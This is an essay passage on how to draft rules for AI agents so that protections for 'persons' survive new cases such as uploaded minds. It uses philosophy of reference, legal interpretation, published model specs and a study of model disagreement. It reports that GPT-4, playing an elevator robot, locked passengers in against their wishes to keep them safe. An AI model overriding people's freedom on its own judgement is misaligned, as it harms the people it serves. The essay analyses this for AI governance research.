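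A protection can guard against gradual redefinition by giving its words the meaning they had on a stated date. In 2026 nobody would have said that a woman chose a scan she had just refused. If the protection uses "choice" in its 2026 sense, an AI system could not gradually come to use the word for whatever it predicts she would have chosen.

Tying "person" to its 2026 meaning does not help with uploads, because that meaning doesn't settle whether they are persons. The drafter also has to say whether the date fixes the list of things people then called persons or the test they were using. The list would exclude uploads, because none existed. Fixing the test would require saying what it was, and several tests fitted everyone alive at the time.

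A fixed date also preserves mistakes. If Arkansas had frozen the meaning of "dead" in 1958, when its court treated breathing as proof of life, a patient on a ventilator might still count as alive there after all brain function had ended, and surgeons who took his heart would then legally be killing him.

### Pointing to people instead of describing them

Another option is to identify the protected people individually instead of describing what a person is. The rule would protect everyone on a register of all people now alive.

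Saul Kripke argued in lectures in 1970 that ordinary names work in roughly this way. The only thing many people know about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagined that a man called Schmidt had really found the proof and that Gödel had stolen it. It seems clear that these people would still have been talking about Gödel, and saying something false about him. If "Gödel" meant "whoever found the proof", they would have been talking about Schmidt. On Kripke's account, someone first attaches a name to a person, and later speakers learn it from earlier ones and intend to use it for the same person. The name therefore refers to that person even if everything the later speakers believe about him is wrong.

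Hilary Putnam held a similar view of words for natural kinds, such as "gold". He imagined a planet whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Putnam thought a visitor from Earth who called this liquid "water" would be mistaken, because its underlying nature differs from that of the samples on Earth. He thought this would be true even in 1750, when no chemist could have told the two apart.

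A protective rule that points to those it protects can still work when its writers' theory about them is false. A rule about "beings with souls" protects no one once the agent applying it concludes that souls don't exist. A rule that names Ana would still protect her, even if its writers believed she had a soul, because her name doesn't depend on that belief to refer to her.

But a register doesn't cover anyone born after its date. The drafter could follow Putnam and add "and anything of the same kind", but Ana is an animal, a thinking being and a large number of cells, so pointing at her doesn't settle which kind is meant. Philosophers call this the *qua problem*. Her upload is excluded if the relevant kind is her species, but may be included if it is thinking and feeling beings.

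Even a name may not settle who is protected once a person has been copied. Kripke explained how a name like "Ana" comes to refer to one woman, but his account doesn't determine which later individual is that woman if two uploads of her are running and the original has gone home.

A register still seems worth having as a minimum. An agent would have to keep protecting everyone listed, whatever theory of persons it adopted, at least while they lived ordinary lives. Treating the register as a complete list of persons would be dangerous, because it might omit a refugee without papers.

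### Stating the purpose

Drafters can also explain what a rule is for. Judges who favour *textualism* apply the ordinary meaning of the words, while those who favour *purposivism* ask what the rule was meant to achieve. Judges can use a rule's purpose to settle cases that the words leave open, as with Fuller's truck in the park, and a purposivist would probably protect Ana's artificial neurons.

A purpose can also shrink a protection. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, played a robot that operated an elevator under Asimov's laws. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm. Passengers told the robot that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown. A couple then got in and insisted on going to the lobby, and the model locked them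 in to keep them safe. It released them later, reasoning that holding them any longer would probably do more harm than good.

One repair is to let a rule's purpose widen its protection but never narrow it. Ana's artificial neurons would gain protection, and a patient with dementia could not lose it through an argument that keeping them alive no longer serves the rule's purpose. This works less well when widening one person's protection narrows someone else's. In the elevator, protecting strangers from infection meant taking away the couple's freedom.

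American courts can also repair a provision through the *absurdity doctrine*, which lets them disregard or modify it when it leads to a result that no reasonable person could endorse. The doctrine would protect Ana at her second stage, when a literal reading of the death statutes would count her as dead while she was awake and eating. It would not settle whether the clinic may delete an upload, because reasonable people would disagree about which is absurd, calling a file a woman or letting the clinic erase her.

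He and colleagues also point out that legislatures leave records of their debates, which can help judges interpret unclear statutes, while developers leave no comparable record for the written principles they use to train AI systems. The most useful part of such a record might be a list of cases the writers considered but left open. For example, a note that they had not decided about uploads would stop a later reader from inventing an intention for them.

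### Covering every serious reading

If drafters can't choose between readings of "person", they can protect anything that counts as a person under at least one serious reading. The CoinRun agent similarly pursued both of its candidate goals. With this approach, nobody would have to decide which of Ana's successors is Ana at her third stage.

Someone still has to decide which readings are serious. Bostrom and Shulman note that many existing theories of consciousness, taken literally, imply that very simple systems could be conscious to some degree, though they say these theories or interpretations could be wrong. If one serious reading counted every conscious thing as a person, the rule might cover a pocket calculator. Drafters would have to exclude such readings, and people who disagree about who counts as a person would then disagree about which readings are serious.

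### Leaving new cases to judges

A rule can instead name the people who will decide the cases it leaves open. Courts keep such decisions consistent by following earlier rulings, having higher courts review lower ones, and giving some laws precedence over others. According to He and colleagues, the usual methods of training AI systems on written principles have no comparable safeguards.

The agent also has to identify the judges, which leads to the same regress as asking its programmers what "programmer" means. Pointing to particular individuals works better here than for persons in general, since a panel might have nine members and a fixed procedure for replacing them. Suppose one member has herself uploaded and two copies claim her seat. The rule could suspend any judge who has been copied until the uncopied judges decide what to do. That seems unfair to uploads, who would initially have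 no vote on their own status, but the agent would still know whose ruling to follow.

Judges also depend on whoever describes the case to them. An agent that asks permission to "close 40 inactive processes" will probably get a different answer from one that asks to delete 40 people. The procedure should let someone argue on the uploads' behalf, and preferably let an upload speak.

### Halting when readings come apart

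A drafter could also require the agent to keep several readings of the rule and compare them before it acts:

1. If every reading permits an action, the agent may go ahead.
2. If every reading forbids it, the agent must not do it.
3. If the readings disagree, the agent stops and refers the case to the judges.

Before the clinic opened, the main readings of "person" would have agreed about nearly everyone, so the agent would rarely have stopped. They would disagree about the first upload, so the agent would stop and would not quietly decide Ana's case when it adopts a new ontology.

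He and colleagues use a measure of disagreement that could serve as the trigger. It is

D = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where p(y) is the share of readers who give verdict *y*. With twelve readers and a yes-or-no question, D is 0 if they all agree, about 0.41 if one dissents and 1 if they split evenly. He and colleagues treat 0.9 or more as high disagreement, which requires at least four dissenters. For an action that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of an upload, one dissenter seems enough reason to stop.

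The trigger works only if at least one reading leads to a different verdict. If all twelve are based on the assumption that persons are organisms, all twelve will permit the deletion.

Stopping can also do harm. An agent that stops in the middle of a software update leaves Ana's implant as it was, but if it also stops the pulses, her depression may return. If it stops paying for electricity, the uploads shut down. The rule therefore has to require that, while the judges deliberate, the agent keep up whatever sustains anyone who might be protected.

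### A thousand paused copies

Sometimes the agent can't wait. Suppose a computer holds 1,000 identical paused copies of Ana, and a hospital needs the machine to save 50 patients before the copies can be moved. The agent thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the rule protects each copy, and it counts losing a protected copy as equal to losing a patient.

| Decision rule | If each copy counts separately | When it would delete them | If identical copies count as one |
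|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the likeliest reading | Deletes them, since 0.7 is more than 0.3 | The chance is below 0.5 | Deletes them |
| Weigh by probability | Keeps them, since 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 is more than 50 | The chance is below 0.05 | Deletes them, since 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 is less than 50 |
| Let any serious reading veto | Keeps them | Never | Keeps them |

If identical copies count as one, weighing by probability gives the opposite answer. The agent would delete the copies even if it were certain that the rule protected them, because it would be comparing one loss with 50. Philosophers disagree about how to count identical copies, so the agent may need a second probability, *q*, for the view that each copy counts separately. The expected loss from deleting them is then 0.3 × (1,000*q* + 1 − *q*), which is more than 50 when *q* is above about 0.166. If *q* were one in six, the expected loss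 would be 50.25, and the agent would keep the copies.

Following the most likely reading has a different weakness, because the result can depend on how someone divides up the readings. Suppose one reading excludes the copies and has a probability of 0.4. Two others, with a probability of 0.3 each, protect them for different reasons. Following the most likely reading would mean deleting the copies, although the probability that they are protected is 0.6.

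Weighing is also easy to exploit. With a million copies on the machine, the agent would keep them unless the chance that they are protected fell below one in 20,000. Anyone able to make that many copies could stop the hospital from using the machine.

It is also unclear what the 0.3 measures. If the doubt is about whether uploads can feel anything, there may be a fact the agent doesn't know, and 0.3 is its estimate. But if the word "person" doesn't settle the case, there is no fact to estimate. The figure could be a forecast of what a court would decide, in which case the copies' protection would depend partly on politics. It could also be the agent's confidence in a moral view, though people disagree about whether such confidence can be traded against lives.

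I think the most serious objection to weighing is that the sample rule is a prohibition. The law doesn't let a surgeon kill one healthy patient to save five others with her organs, or even 50. An agent that weighs expected losses would allow the killing, so it replaces the prohibition with a calculation, which is a much larger change than extending the prohibition to uploads.

A drafter could keep the prohibition and add a threshold, for example by forbidding any deliberate deletion with at least a 0.1 chance of ending a protected life, however many other lives it would save. If deleting the copies had a 0.3 chance of doing so, the agent would keep them whether they counted as 1,000 or as one, so this rule does not depend on how anyone counts them. But the 50 patients would die, and it would be hard to justify choosing 0.1 over 0.05 or 0.2.

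### The cost of protecting everything

Those 50 deaths are the clearest harm from letting any reading veto an action. A veto is also even easier to exploit than weighing, because a single copy is enough. A data centre owner could stop creditors from taking a machine by leaving one paused upload on it.

Wide protection would also require a lot of inspection. Bostrom and Shulman think society would have to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including privately owned computers, because someone could imprison or kill such a mind without anyone outside noticing. They suggest that a digital inspector could examine a machine, report any crime and then discard its memories of everything else. This would reduce the loss of privacy, but people would have to trust the inspector, so Bostrom and Shulman suggest publishing its source code for anyone to check.

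Protection can be partial, however. Bostrom and Shulman point out that two beings can have the same moral status without having a claim to the same treatment. They also suggest preserving the states of early AI systems so that people could compensate them once strict safety measures were no longer necessary. A similar approach could work for uploads whose status is unclear, since a paused upload could be stored and possibly restarted later. If storing one cost $10 a year and running one cost $10,000, an annual budget of $1 million could store 100,000 uploads or run 100.

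The 1,000 paused copies of Ana would take especially little space to store because they are identical. With a little warning, the clinic could save one file and a note of how many copies there were, then later restart all 1,000. On most of the views about copying, nobody would lose anything except time. This wouldn't work for copies that had run separately for a year, since each would have memories that the others lacked.

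But storage is a poor substitute for living, and an owner might keep an upload paused indefinitely and call it protection. A drafter could prevent this by setting a deadline for the judges to decide whether to restart her.

### What AI developers have written

Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its AI model Claude is a list of principles for choosing between two responses. He et al. turned 56 of these principles into rules, which refer to "everyone's privacy", "life, liberty, and personal security" and risks "for humanity". Each rule is about a sentence long, and none defines who belongs to "everyone" or "humanity".

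*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution. A text that relies on character leaves new cases largely to the model's judgement. That may be better than a bad rule, but it makes Ana's protection depend on the model's concept of a person, which could change as the model becomes more capable.

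OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgement "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The text therefore provides for new cases in general. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care, one of the five values, as attending to the circumstances of "those affected". That phrase is broad enough that it could include an upload without anyone deciding whether she is a person.

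The strictest principles use narrower words. Mowshowitz reports that the "red lines" have not changed since the previous edition. In that edition, OpenAI (2025) wrote that "human safety and human rights are paramount" and that "humanity should be in control" of how AI is used. It defined "assistant", "user", "developer" and "token", but not "person", "human" or "humanity". A user is someone who uses a product, so an upload of Ana who opened an account could give the model instructions as a user, but the text would not settle whether her safety was "human safety".

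The 2026 text is much clearer about choice. It tells the model to help users reflect, but not to treat a prediction about what someone might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". This rules out the reading that would let the clinic's predictor order a scan Ana had refused. However, the sentence protects only the user, who in Ana's case might be the clinic.

Mowshowitz also notes that the model should apply the same approach to OpenAI's own instructions, including those in the Spec. In a new case, it should ask the people responsible instead of privately deciding what they would have wanted, which is close to a requirement to stop and ask. The previous edition also required the model to do nothing when two of its top-level principles conflict. Doing nothing would protect an upload from deletion, but not from a power cut that the model could have prevented.

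Mowshowitz reports that users can now override the principle of controlling side effects. This could weaken her protection, because the loss of an upload might be a side effect if the clinic asked a model to free some disk space. Mowshowitz mentions an AI model's view that the change makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Mowshowitz also criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. Worked examples are probably the easiest place for a developer to deal with uploads, since an example can show a model whom to ask without defining "person".

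Microsoft published its draft code of conduct for AI models on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes its core philosophy in terms of how much "people matter". *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft aims to ensure that "humans retain meaningful control" over the development of superintelligence. *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, calling it a constitution of sorts for future models.

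In a code like this, "humans" refers both to those the models protect and to those who control the models, but these groups need not be the same. Someone could accept that an upload deserves protection from deletion and still refuse to let a thousand copies of one engineer supervise a powerful AI system. Microsoft is consulting the public before a later version of the code guides its models in 2027 and beyond. If that version leaves "humans" undefined, a single decision about whether uploads are human could determine both whether they are protected and whether they may control the models.

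### How differently models read one rule

He and colleagues measured how much AI models disagree about ordinary cases. They had five openly available models read 1,000 real conversations between people and a chatbot and judge whether the chatbot's response complied with each of the 56 rules adapted from Claude's 2023 constitution.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Two rules produced disagreement in more than 85 per cent of conversations. One concerned equality and fair treatment, and the other required that a response "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

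These figures make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it is, because a single differing answer counts as a split. If the five models erred independently and each gave its usual answer in 87 per cent of cases, they would still split over a rule half the time. They would split 85 per cent of the time if each gave its usual answer in only about 68 per cent of cases, which is poor for a yes-or-no question. Some of the disagreement may arise because a rule about humanity has no obvious application to a request for help with a spreadsheet. The models were also relatively small and dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer models might agree more.

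The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to tell every model to use the same interpretive strategy. They tested twelve strategies based on legal methods, such as reading the words narrowly or considering their purpose, on five of the most disputed rules and 5,000 conversations. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no strategy to follow. How much a strategy helped varied, though, and only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

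The other remedy was to reword the rules. One model read each rule under all twelve strategies, and a second model suggested small changes that would make the verdicts agree more often. The score below is the disagreement measure D averaged over the 5,000 conversations.

| What the rule is about | Original score | Score after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
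| Privacy, family and property | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These small edits produced large improvements, but some may have changed what the rules require. The original rule on torture required the model to "discourage and oppose" it, while the revised rule only forbids promoting or condoning it. (The paper's discussion reverses these two versions.) A model that said nothing about torture would satisfy the revised rule but might break the original. Seven people checked the revisions, though, and most saw no substantial change in meaning in the selected versions.

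He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgements need not match what a rule's writers intended. Ana faces a further problem because, as with the similarity scores for neural networks, agreement about ordinary cases shows very little about uploads. If the researchers added cases about uploads, their method would favour the wording that was easiest to apply consistently. "A living member of *Homo sapiens*" would probably score very well, but it would leave every upload unprotected.

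A developer could instead use the same measurement to find undecided cases. It would run the panel on invented cases like Ana's and give the ones that split the panel to human judges, who could consider them before anyone faces a real decision about switching off a server.
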